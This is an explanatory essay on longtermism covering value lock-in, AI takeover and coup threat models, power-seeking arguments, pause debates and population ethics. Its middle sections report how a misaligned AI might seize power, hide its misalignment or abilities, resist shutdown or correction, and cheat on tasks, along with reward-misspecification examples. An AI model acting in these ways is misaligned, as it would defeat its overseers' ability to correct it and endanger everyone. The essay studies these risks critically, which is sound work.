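Rulers would have strong reasons to attempt lock-in. A burst of new weapons and ideas would threaten their position, and measures such as mass surveillance would protect it. If they could live indefinitely, self-interest alone would make them want to keep power. Overall, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems taking control. He does not claim to be confident that any of the lock-in mechanisms will operate.

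### How long has influence lasted so far?

Rulers have often tried to lock in their subjects' beliefs, and Forethought gives several examples. Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed it a few years later. In 1978 Pol Pot reportedly told his followers to "purify the party", but a Vietnamese invasion drove him from power the following January. These cases are good evidence that rulers will try to lock in their values, but not that they will succeed.

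Destroying a rival's values has been easier than locking in one's own. Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But two centuries later the Catholic Church lost much of northern Europe to the Protestants.

Economists have found that some attitudes last for centuries without anyone planning it. In 2012 Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns where Jews were attacked during the Black Death with towns where they were not. The towns with pogroms had more violence against Jews in the 1920s and more votes for the Nazi Party, nearly six hundred years later. The connection was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, which suggests that contact with outsiders weakens old attitudes.

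Such findings may make influence look more durable than it is. In 2019 the economist Morgan Kelly re-examined a large number of these studies and found that many overstate their evidence, because places near each other tend to be alike for many reasons. In many cases, random data with a similar geographical pattern explained the modern outcome just as well. Researchers are also more likely to write about an old attitude that survived than about the many that left no trace.

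Greaves and Tarsney accept that a world of democracies and a world of surveillance states might both be persistent, and that a push now could affect which one we end up in. But they see no clear mechanism that would make such improvements last, and they object that the field is extremely crowded. Over thousands of years, huge numbers of talented people have tried to change values and institutions, in hundreds of competing directions.

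Any estimate of what a new campaign would achieve is therefore largely a guess. MacAskill replies that the case for ignoring such campaigns rests on guesses too. Greaves and Tarsney suggest starting from the assumption that any given choice hardly affects the long-run odds, and moving only a little from it when the evidence is weak.

That assumption settles the matter only if it is very strong. If someone sees even a 1% chance that a campaign would improve the odds of a good future by 1 in 1,000, the expected improvement is 1 in 100,000, which is enormous when the whole future is at stake. The historical record gives good reason to doubt large effects, but it can hardly rule out a 1% chance.

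AI also changes how long a reform has to last by ordinary means. Without AI, a reform made in 1800 would have to survive thousands of generations of people who could undo it. If lock-in comes in 2050, a reform made today only has to survive until then, when AI would begin to preserve it. Forethought suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may turn out to be an example. Their liberal values have survived, in modified form, for over 250 years, and would last far longer if the United States built the first superintelligence and wrote those values into institutions that AI enforced.

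This work is also less crowded, since many people defend democracy but few study how AI might be used to overthrow it. These arguments all depend on the lock-in mechanisms working, and even supporters admit that the evidence is thin. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case and calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

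Extinction's effects may also be less lasting than they look. Forethought gives a better than even chance that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, there would be about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, there is a 25% chance that the region stays empty. If the replacements would be as good as us on average, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than it seems. Someone who thinks they would be worse is already judging how the values of future civilisations compare.

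### What AI systems do to values now

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, list lock-in as one of four ways AI could affect the far future, alongside global catastrophe, extinction and other trajectory changes. Their example is a totalitarian regime that AI makes robust. No one can directly test whether such a regime would last, but researchers have begun to study a milder process.

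*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, a 2025 paper by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, describes a feedback loop in which chatbots learn people's beliefs from text and repeat them to users, who then write more text for the next chatbots to learn from. The researchers simulated the loop and examined records of real conversations with ChatGPT's models. They found that the diversity of ideas in the conversations dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower.

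This fits the hypothesis, but other changes, such as new users or new uses for chatbots, could also reduce diversity. The records cover far too short a period to show whether the effect would last even a generation. Still, the loop can operate without a dictator or police robots, so spreading political power would not be enough to prevent it.

### Widening the moral circle

*Moral circle expansion* means extending moral concern to beings that society now neglects, such as farmed animals or digital minds. Greaves and Tarsney mention it as one way of trying to improve humanity's values permanently. They cite a 2021 paper by Jacy Reese Anthis and Eze Paez, who argue that caring about one excluded group makes people more likely to care about others. If so, campaigning for farmed animals today might eventually help digital minds.

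The significance of early decisions about AI systems' legal status could be very high. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) predicts that almost all future beings will be digital, because they can multiply faster than humans, live in more environments and travel more easily between stars. If people settle AI systems' legal status early and AI then enforces it, the decision will affect nearly everyone who ever lives. The outcome also looks plausibly contingent, because companies that profit from owning AI systems would have a reason to train them not to ask for rights.

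The longtermist case for animal campaigns is weakest on whether their effects will last. A campaign for better cages helps the far future only if concern for chickens carries over to digital minds and survives until somebody decides how to treat them. That is a reason to work directly on the status of AI systems, but mistakes there could turn out very badly. If AI systems feel nothing, giving them rights would require large sacrifices from humans and benefit nobody. If they have equal political rights, their numbers would soon give them almost all the votes. Forethought admits it has no good answer to how humans and digital beings should live together, and would prefer temporary rules to permanent ones.

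### Delay or entrench?

*Beyond Existential Risk* distinguishes changing when lock-in happens from improving what gets locked in. *How to Make the Future Better* lists ideas of both kinds and warns that many may prove misguided or even harmful.

Delaying lock-in appeals to anyone who is unsure which values are right. One way to delay it is to give laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under temporary agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

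Forethought suggests similar limits on claims to resources in space. For example, a treaty could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. Such a clause might be easy to add now, while few negotiators expect it to matter.

An expiry date only works if someone can refuse renewal. The subjects of a world state with an AI army could not, so delaying lock-in also requires preventing any one group from gaining that much power. A leader might seize power by using AI systems secretly loyal to him, or by denying everyone else access to the most capable systems. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups.

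Ways of keeping options open can conflict. A country far ahead of its rivals in AI could slow down at the most dangerous stage without being overtaken, but its lead might also let it dominate the world. Forethought suggests that the United States could promise to share power and wealth with China in return for being allowed to go first, arguing that 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. The expected share is the same either way, so the deal is better only if the country dislikes risk or would gain little from the last fifth of the pie, or if racing would make the pie smaller.

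There is a serious argument for entrenching good values now. Forethought thinks the world is probably more democratic than it would be in most reruns of history. If so, we have been lucky, and waiting risks losing that advantage. Suppose today's values would produce a future worth 60 out of 100, and that waiting a century would raise this to 80 if people reflected well, or lower it to 20 if a tyrant took over. Waiting is better only if the chance of the good result is above two in three. People who doubt that reflection will go so well have a reason to act early, but the same reasoning gives fascists who fear that democracy will win a reason to entrench their own values.

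A middle course is to lock in good methods of thinking instead of particular conclusions. Forethought argues that a slightly flawed way of reflecting on morality may correct itself, while a slightly flawed moral view is more likely to persist. AI systems might therefore do more good if they were uncertain about ethics and tried to find out what is right. But developers also want AI systems that let people correct or shut them down, and a system that followed its own moral conclusions might resist. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial.

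MacAskill's ideal is a *long reflection*, in which humanity makes itself safe from catastrophe and then spends centuries, if necessary, debating what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. He says this would need some control over competition, and mentions international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous.

Hanson objects that a power strong enough to enforce such rules could itself cause lock-in. He expects values to converge much faster under central regulators than under open competition, and suspects that many people want regulation because they think their own values are best but would lose in open competition. Clarke and Whittlestone note that without coordination, competing groups must use part of their resources to keep up militarily and economically, or be outcompeted, so they cannot devote everything to what they value. Central control and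 open competition could each narrow humanity's options, which is a reason to prefer limited agreements, such as a temporary ban on claiming other star systems, to a powerful world authority.

### Would longtermists lock in longtermism?

MacAskill's lock-in paradox is that people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Persson and Savulescu interpret this as locking in tolerance. They warn that a tolerant society also tolerates people who oppose tolerance, who might win power and impose their own values permanently.

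An institution can consistently protect open debate without protecting any particular conclusion, much as a constitution can entrench elections without choosing the winner. But such a rule is not neutral, because someone certain that her religion is true loses something important if the law forbids her to make it permanent. Longtermists would have to accept the same restriction. If their descendants reflected carefully and decided that longtermism was false, the institution would have to let them abandon it.

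Persson and Savulescu think that longtermism is unlikely to become locked in. It would first have to become a leading ideal throughout the world, and abstract concern for people we will never meet motivates most of us far less than concern for our families does. MacAskill admits that even he took a long time to accept longtermism. This argument is convincing if lock-in needs wide popular support, but a small group in control of the first AGI could impose an ideal that few people shared. Longtermism could become permanent that way, but this would require the concentration of power that longtermists want to prevent.

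Persson and Savulescu also doubt MacAskill's reason for optimism, which is that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. They reply that harm is much easier to cause than good. A driver could kill many people in a crowd on any day, but almost nobody could save as many in a day. Selfish aims and plain mistakes could therefore produce a terrible future that nobody wanted. A government trying only to protect itself might likewise lock in a bad arrangement.

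They conclude that protecting the future requires moral enhancement, possibly by biological means, to make people less partial to themselves and those close to them. If it worked, more people might take distant generations seriously. But if the change were heritable, it would be a way of designing people to hold particular values, and a mistake about which values to strengthen could become very hard to undo.

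## Does longtermism make AI the top priority?

Many longtermists regard AI as the leading source of existential risk this century, as Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes. Longtermism itself says nothing about AI, so the step from one to the other needs some premises about the technology:

1. AI systems powerful enough to transform the world may arrive soon, so people alive today can influence how they turn out.
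2. Such systems could cause a permanent loss or lock in a bad state of affairs.
3. Work done now can change the odds.
4. Extra money or labour does more good here than on other ways of helping the far future.

The first three premises make AI a priority. Calling it the top priority also requires the fourth, which depends on what everybody else is doing and could become false as more people join the field.

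If superintelligence were two centuries away, a donor might do better to invest her money, but some developers expect it much sooner. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted a "country of geniuses in a data center" in an essay earlier in 2026. Amodei thought it would arrive perhaps as soon as late 2026, though it might take a few years longer. His company sells AI, so he has a stake in the forecast. But the longtermist argument requires only a serious chance that such systems will arrive within a few decades.

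Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways AI could cause a permanent loss. In the first, an AI takeover, a system of roughly human ability designs better versions of itself until it far surpasses people. Most aims are easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so the system has a reason to seize control and to kill or permanently suppress humanity. In the second, a human ruler uses AI to entrench his own power, creating the permanent dictatorship described earlier. An AI that took over could keep control by the same means.

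To improve the odds of a good outcome from AI, technical researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, and policy specialists try to get countries and companies to cooperate instead of racing.

### How high is the risk?

Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence about how much good work to reduce AI risk does. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as human extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. Together, these assumptions imply that $1 billion lowers the risk by at least one in 100,000, so each $100 lowers it by at least one in a trillion. That reduction is worth at least a trillion lives on their main estimate of the future's size, a million on the low estimate and 100 on the restricted one.

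Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100, so AI work does 4,000 times as much good even on the restricted estimate. If the risk were ten times lower and the spending prevented one catastrophe in 40,000 instead of one in a hundred, AI work would still match bednets. However, the level of risk and the effect of the spending are both guesses, and the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives already assumes that humanity will probably survive its other dangers.

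The 0.1% figure is deliberately lower than most experts' estimates. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018, 352 AI researchers gave a median of 5% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from human-level AI. People at the 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks had given the same median for AI, but Greaves and MacAskill see less reason to suspect AI researchers in general of being unusually worried than people at such a conference. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the risk from misaligned AI over the next hundred years at one in ten, most of his one-in-six total for all existential risks.

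Later opinions differ even more. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments for expecting a catastrophe fail. Nobody has a record of forecasting such events, so there is no good way to judge these opinions by their holders' past accuracy.

The spending estimate is also out of date. When Greaves and MacAskill made it in 2021, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year on that risk. At that rate, spending the billion dollars would have taken more than thirty years. Many more people now work on AI safety, so an extra dollar probably achieves less than it did then.

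### Would AI systems seek power?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has broken the takeover argument into six claims about what will happen by 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and act, and will be able to afford them.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
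4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all control.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

If someone gives each of the six claims an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole argument has about a 26% chance of being right (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). At 60% per claim, that falls to about 5%. To reach Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1%, each claim would need a chance of slightly less than one in three.

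Thorstad's June 2026 paper challenges the third and fourth claims. People usually defend them by appealing to *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he denies that most agents would therefore do whatever it takes to get it. He would find money very useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The takeover argument works only if a wide range of AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

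A system can be misaligned without being nearly that dangerous. Thorstad's example is an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. In experiments, AI systems have often learned the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded one system for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, while modern language models have learned a great deal about what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

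That answer is weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do. It shows that the model can predict what a good agent would say, but a system can do this without having a good agent's values. Thorstad himself notes that an AI planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans. Current models also sometimes cheat on tasks, even when they seem to understand what the user wanted.

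Thorstad has a better objection to the mathematical argument for power-seeking. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most possible sets of values, an agent does better by keeping its options open. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room where it can settle permanently into any of nine states. If it cares almost entirely about the long run, it will choose whichever of the ten final states, including shutdown, it values most. If we assign ten different values to those states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest value in a tenth of the orders, and the agent avoids it in the rest.

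Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states, the same method implies that the agent will choose to go there in 90 orders out of 99. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would treat all 90 states as essentially the same. If it would, we learn little from counting states about whether it would accept being shut down.

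The theorem also gives every ordering of values equal weight, whereas training makes some values much more likely than others. If you randomly rearranged the values of someone who helps an old lady across the road, most of the results would favour robbing, blackmailing or killing her, but that doesn't mean the helper was kind only by luck.

These objections show that the theorem alone can't establish that takeover is likely. Whether training will reliably give a superintelligence good values is a separate question. Amodei has dismissed instrumental convergence as too theoretical, saying that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out wrong. Haggstrom replies that nobody denied there would be complications, and that Amodei needs to explain why they would favour humanity. He adds that current systems are beginning to show enough awareness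 of their situation that a future system might hide its misalignment or its full abilities.

Thorstad argues that strong claims about AI risk need strong arguments, and that doubts about those claims make problems such as poverty and climate change relatively more attractive as priorities. This is a serious challenge to anyone who thinks that disaster is nearly certain. It has less force against Greaves and MacAskill, who need only a small probability of disaster, although the smaller that probability is, the more their case depends on the enormous number of future lives. It also doesn't remove the danger from human rulers, because even if very few people want to control the whole world, as Thorstad says, one of them could do so with a sufficiently powerful AI.

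### Who would direct the future?

Longtermists often discuss AI takeover alongside asteroids and pandemics, but an AI system that took over would probably keep building a civilisation, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might leave none. The AI system might settle the galaxy, because more energy and matter would help it achieve almost any aim. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the population in such a future could be vast. Most of it might consist of AI systems whose welfare matters as much as ours does.

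The long-run loss from a takeover is therefore the difference in value between the future the AI would create and the one people would otherwise have created. If the AI's future were worth 40% as much, the loss would be 60%. Greaves and MacAskill's figures are for catastrophes at least as bad as extinction. If the loss were 60% instead, $100 of AI work would be worth 60 lives on their restricted estimate, still far more than $100 of bednets would save. The long-run case for preventing takeover would fail only if the AI's future were expected to be almost as good as ours, or better. Even then, a takeover that killed everyone alive would be a terrible crime against them.

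A preference for human control need not be merely a bias towards our own species, although some utilitarians suspect that it is. An AI civilisation might contain no conscious beings, or contain many and care nothing about their suffering. But it should be compared with the people who would actually hold power, and they might also use it badly. There is very little evidence about how either future would turn out.

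This issue became part of a public debate about longtermist priorities in May 2026. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) noticed that people who used to focus on extinction now often worked on other dangers, especially extreme concentration of power among humans. This puzzled her, because extinction is such a clear example of a lasting effect. She believes that the effects of people's actions usually fade, often within a few years, and that it's extremely hard to predictably affect anything other than extinction over the long run.

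MacAskill replied that in most cases where AI disempowers humanity, humans survive and AI still spreads to the stars, so AI safety isn't really about extinction. He thinks that if a pandemic killed everyone, another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve. He therefore estimated a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He estimated a more than 50% chance of an event by then that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation. He said the chance of an event with a predictably good or bad effect would be lower, but not by enough to change his conclusion.

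The two percentages can't be compared directly, because one event would destroy nearly everything and the other might make only a small difference. Suppose the chances are exactly 1% and 50%. More is at stake in the second group of events if they change the future's value by more than 2% on average, because half of 2% is 1%. That condition is easy to meet if AI could lock in anything from a good constitution to a dictatorship. But the comparison also depends on how easily people can change each outcome, and preventing a pandemic might be easier than improving a constitution.

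The estimate of less than 1% does not mean that MacAskill thinks humanity is safe. In *Better Futures*, he used an 80% chance of survival as an illustration, and he counted any near-total loss of value as a failure to survive, even if a civilisation controlled by AI continued.

Other people in the discussion questioned his estimates. Tristan Katz said there were compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result if humanity loses control. MacAskill answered that, even then, the chance of the species surviving past 2100 might be 80% or more. He argued that supporting all of current civilisation would take only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so an AI would need only a very slight reason to keep some people alive, such as curiosity about them or a promise it had made them. A commenter called Linch mostly agreed, but expected a takeover to kill either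 fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%. Whether people would survive a takeover matters enormously to everyone alive, but it matters less when comparing long-run futures, because an AI civilisation would probably continue either way.

Another commenter, Jari, asked whether MacAskill had allowed for mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that existing life might have few defences against. Jari also pointed out that people might invent easier ways to destroy the world in the next 75 years. This challenges the lower estimate more directly, because a sufficiently destructive technology could leave nothing for another civilisation to evolve from.

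Ben Millwood questioned whether extinction is as special as Hutchinson thinks. People who expect extinction risk to become permanently low usually cite space settlement as the reason. But if spreading across many star systems protects humanity from extinction, it might protect our ideas and institutions too.

Vasco Grilo made a more general point using the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens. Even if the ban lasts forever, extra spending on the campaign might only have brought it forward by three to ten years, because it would have passed anyway. The same could be true of AI safeguards. If a government adopts a rule against AI-assisted coups in 2028 that it would otherwise have adopted in 2030, the campaign for it changes the far future only if somebody would have used those two years to seize power permanently. This weakens the longtermist case for work on power concentration,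 but less so if AI is advancing so fast that two years could decide the outcome.

Hutchinson remained unsure. She was inclined to give dangers other than extinction somewhat more priority than before, but worried that she was partly following fashion.

### Which AI problems come first?

MacAskill also reported a survey he had run at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. He asked participants to imagine assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on anything, and to rank nine areas for her. Their combined ranking was:

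| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled concentration of human power |
| 2 | Misaligned AI that seeks power |
| 3 (tied) | AI's effect on reasoning, coordination and decision-making |
| 3 (tied) | Governance after AGI |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | AI character, meaning the values and dispositions of AI systems |
| 7 | AI wellbeing and rights |
| 8 | Acausal trade, or cooperation between agents who can't communicate |
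| 9 | Space governance |

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to fill in the form were probably not typical even of people at the summit. The ranking is a useful list of what some specialists take seriously, but it's poor evidence of what longtermists in general believe.

The question also concerns where one more person would help most, which depends on how many people already work in each area. MacAskill estimates that AI safety gets perhaps ten to a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, as work on AI-enabled concentration of human power. Suppose AI safety gets thirty times as much, and each doubling of effort solves the same fraction of either problem. An extra person would then do more good working on misalignment only if it were more than thirty times as important as power concentration. So someone could think misalignment is the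 greater danger and still advise the next recruit to work on power concentration.

Hutchinson offers three further reasons for the shift. AI systems understand human intentions better than many people expected ten years ago, which makes alignment look more promising. AI is improving fast enough that governments may not adapt in time, but slowly enough for ambitious people to notice its value and plan to control it. And the American federal government seems unusually hostile to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers. She also suspects that some of the causes have little to do with evidence. For instance, more people worry about concentrated power than about extinction, which gives campaigners a reason to emphasise concentrated power.

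The dangers of an AI takeover and a human coup overlap. Legal protection could help whistleblowers at AI companies expose both a dangerous model and a plan for a coup. A commenter called Bella added that a dictator might give AI systems more control to help him stay in power, which would make it easier for the AI systems to take over. But some work helps with only one of the dangers. A technique that makes an AI perfectly obedient reduces the risk of AI takeover, but it would also help a would-be dictator seize power.

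People who work on AI and collective reasoning want societies to make good decisions before anything becomes permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests using AI to help people reflect on their values, or even building systems that can produce new ethical arguments better than any human can. This could help with every other problem on the list. But the same ability would make an AI very good at propaganda, and it would be hard to tell whether it had persuaded people with good arguments or merely effective ones.

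Governance after AGI includes questions such as whether there should be a world government and who should own resources in space. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends that altruists look for "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least one part in a thousand. By that standard, preventing a 0.1% risk of losing everything counts for as much as improving a guaranteed future by 0.1%. The threshold helps compare very different problems, though nobody can yet measure whether a particular decision about space law meets it.

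If digital minds ever exist in large numbers, their welfare could matter more than anything else on the list. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for a civilisation that stays on Earth imply about 10,000 digital beings for every biological person, so how well the future went would depend almost entirely on how well those beings' lives went. Greaves and MacAskill think leading theories in the philosophy of mind support the possibility of conscious computers.

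Even if an AI system can feel pain, we might not be able to trust its reports, since developers can train it to claim or deny almost anything. Research on how to detect consciousness in AI systems would therefore be useful whether or not they turn out to be conscious. It is less clear that longtermists should campaign for AI rights now. Better treatment of today's systems affects the far future only if it influences how people treat much more advanced ones, and if people would not have learned to treat those well anyway. This may help explain why the area ranks seventh despite the enormous numbers.

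The top four areas all concern AI, so rejecting the takeover argument would not remove AI from the top of this list. But all four depend on the premise that very powerful systems will arrive fairly soon. If AI progress stopped for a century, the case for each of them would weaken, while biological risks would remain. Longtermism therefore makes AI the leading candidate for top priority for people who accept that premise, but it does not determine which AI problem they should work on.

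### Should longtermists want AI to slow down?

Longtermism seems at first to favour delaying AI strongly. On Alexandrie and Eden's figures, settling space a year later would mean losing about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If a one-year delay to AI also delayed settlement by a full year but lowered the risk of losing everything by 0.001 percentage points, the gain would be about 50,000 times the loss. People alive today would lose much more in proportion, because some of them would die before AI could produce new medical treatments, but they are a tiny fraction of everyone who might ever live.

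This argument leaves out the other dangers that humanity faces while it waits. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarises a 2021 model by Binder that includes them. In the model, each year of waiting carries a background risk, such as nuclear war, but also gives people time to make AI safer. Under these assumptions, they should launch superintelligence once the background risk of waiting another year is at least as large as the proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch.

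If the background risk is 0.3% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 10% and halves every ten years, the best time to launch is after about thirteen years, when the AI risk has fallen to roughly 4%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent can easily be rational for humanity. It warns that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks, so sharing safety techniques with them might not always make the world safer.

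Bostrom's calculations consider only people who exist now. He compares building superintelligence to surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. If people can expect to live another 40 years without it and 1,400 years with it, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below about 97%, because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, which is more than 40. When he allows for safety improving over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses slowly.

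Longtermists can conclude little from these results about what they should do, since Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that its perspective is correct, but that it might form part of a more plausible view. Haggstrom objects that policymakers may treat the results as advice anyway. He worries especially about the results' effect on Amodei, who insists that pushing ahead with AI is the only option. Haggstrom also criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Future people can't consent, so a longtermist who accepted this principle would still need another way to protect them.

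Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, supports faster AI progress mainly because he expects it to bring better medicine and greater wealth to billions of people alive today. He points out that almost nobody would accept a devastating war because of a calculation that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years. This comparison is a good reason to distrust precise predictions about the distant future, but a weaker reason to speed up AI, because someone can also favor a slower pace to avoid deaths in the next few decades.

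For a longtermist, the main argument against a pause is that it could make the long-term outcome worse. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists many ways this might happen. Development could move to less careful countries or to secret military projects, where a coup would be easier. Computer chips could keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden and more dangerous leap in AI capabilities when the pause ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a powerful surveillance system, which could become permanent.

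A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban. If there were a 1% chance of this, and humanity could achieve very little of its potential without superintelligence, the pause would have to reduce other existential risks by about one percentage point to be worthwhile. Someone who thought misaligned AI had a 20% chance of destroying the future would consider a pause that halved this risk well worth it, but someone who put the chance at 0.5% would not, because even eliminating the risk would reduce it by only half a percentage point.

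The type of pause therefore matters at least as much as its length. A company that is ahead of its rivals could use its lead to do extra safety work, but this pause would end when another company caught up, and Bostrom notes that current leads last only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but an exemption for national security might concentrate power in the army. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, which could avoid this concentration of power if countries could check that everyone obeyed it. But if the ban lasted too long, there would be nowhere left to continue the research.

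Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AGI is possible and then being ready to pause before using it widely, because researchers could then test the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like. Longtermists can accept this reason for a late pause without agreeing that earlier development should be fast. If AI is already helping someone gain lasting power, waiting until the last stage to pause could be too late.

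## How do the priorities change with one's ethics?

Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of what $100 can achieve count each additional future life as a benefit. Many people, including some longtermists, think that creating a happy person benefits nobody. *Animals and Longtermism* points out that people with very different values can all give priority to the long-term future, so there is no single longtermist list of causes.

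Imagine a funder choosing between two projects. Humanity will very probably survive, and if it does, 100 trillion more people will live. Of these, 99% will have good lives, each worth 10 units of wellbeing, and 1% will have miserable lives, each worth −10. The survival project lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million. The improvement project doesn't affect that risk, but it has a one-in-a-million chance of making all 100 trillion lives good.

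Total utilitarians add up everyone's wellbeing. For them this future is worth 980 trillion units, so the survival project adds 980 million in expectation. The improvement project could raise a trillion lives from −10 to 10, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is worth 20 million units. The survival project is therefore worth 49 times as much. The improvement project would be worth more if it were 50 times more likely to succeed. Survival itself would be bad if most future lives were going to be miserable.

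The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare moral views on the same choice.

| Moral view | Preferred project | Cause it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Survival | Preventing extinction, or any improvement big enough to compete |
| Average utilitarianism | Survival, if future people will live better than the average being | Preventing extinction, on the same condition |
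| Narrow person-affecting view: only effects on particular people count | Survival, for the sake of people alive now | Helping present people, including by protecting them from catastrophe |
| Wide person-affecting view: future people count, but extra people don't | Improvement | Shaping AI, values and institutions |
| Asymmetry: miserable new lives count against an outcome, happy ones don't count for it | Improvement | Preventing miserable lives |
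| Suffering-focused ethics | Improvement | Preventing suffering on an astronomical scale |
| Total utilitarianism, if future people farm animals as we do | Improvement, if it reaches animals | Changing how people value animals |
| Strict limits on adding up small benefits | Usually neither | Large, nearly certain benefits to present people |

### If extinction is worse for nobody

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so they lose nothing. Extinction is still terrible for the people it kills. With about eight billion people alive, the survival project saves 8,000 of them in expectation.

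Someone who cares only about present people can still have a strong reason to prevent extinction. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion of AI work lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If every such catastrophe killed everyone soon, this would save 80,000 present people in expectation, compared with 250,000 if the same money went to bednets. But if the risk from AI were one in ten, as Toby Ord estimates, and the money still removed 1% of it, the figure would be eight million. Such a person could therefore put AI first, though her case would depend on the risk being high rather than on the size of the future.

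Longtermists who doubt that adding people makes the world better can follow Greaves and MacAskill's advice and focus on AI instead, since a vast population may exist whichever way AI develops. The *non-identity problem* makes this shift from preventing extinction to improving the future harder to justify than it looks.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses the case of Hiroko, who has an infection, to explain the problem. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who will be able to see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers wellbeing, and invites readers who disagree to substitute another condition. Most people think Hiroko should wait. But if she doesn't, the blind child can't complain of being worse off, because that child would otherwise never have existed.

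A successful attempt to improve the far future would change who lives in it. A law that changed how AI develops, for example, would also change which people met and when they had children. After enough generations, probably nobody alive would have existed without the law. Such an attempt may therefore produce a happier future without making any particular person happier than they would otherwise have been.

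Narrow person-affecting views imply that a happier future is no better than a less happy one if the two contain different people. Greaves and MacAskill think this implication makes the views implausible. Wide person-affecting views pair off the people in the two futures and compare each pair, so they can count the happier future as better. This agrees with Parfit's principle that if two populations are the same size, the one with higher average wellbeing is better, other things being equal.

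A wide view preserves the case for the improvement project, but its holder has to accept that one future can be worse than another without being worse for anybody in particular. She then needs some other reason to deny that extinction is worse in the same way.

### Happy lives and miserable lives

Many people believe that a couple has no duty to conceive a child who would be happy, but does have a duty not to conceive one whose life would be full of suffering. In its simplest form, this asymmetry reverses the total utilitarian's verdict. The survival project adds 99 million happy lives and a million miserable ones in expectation. If the happy lives count for nothing, its long-run effect is bad, while the improvement project's is good because it prevents a million miserable lives.

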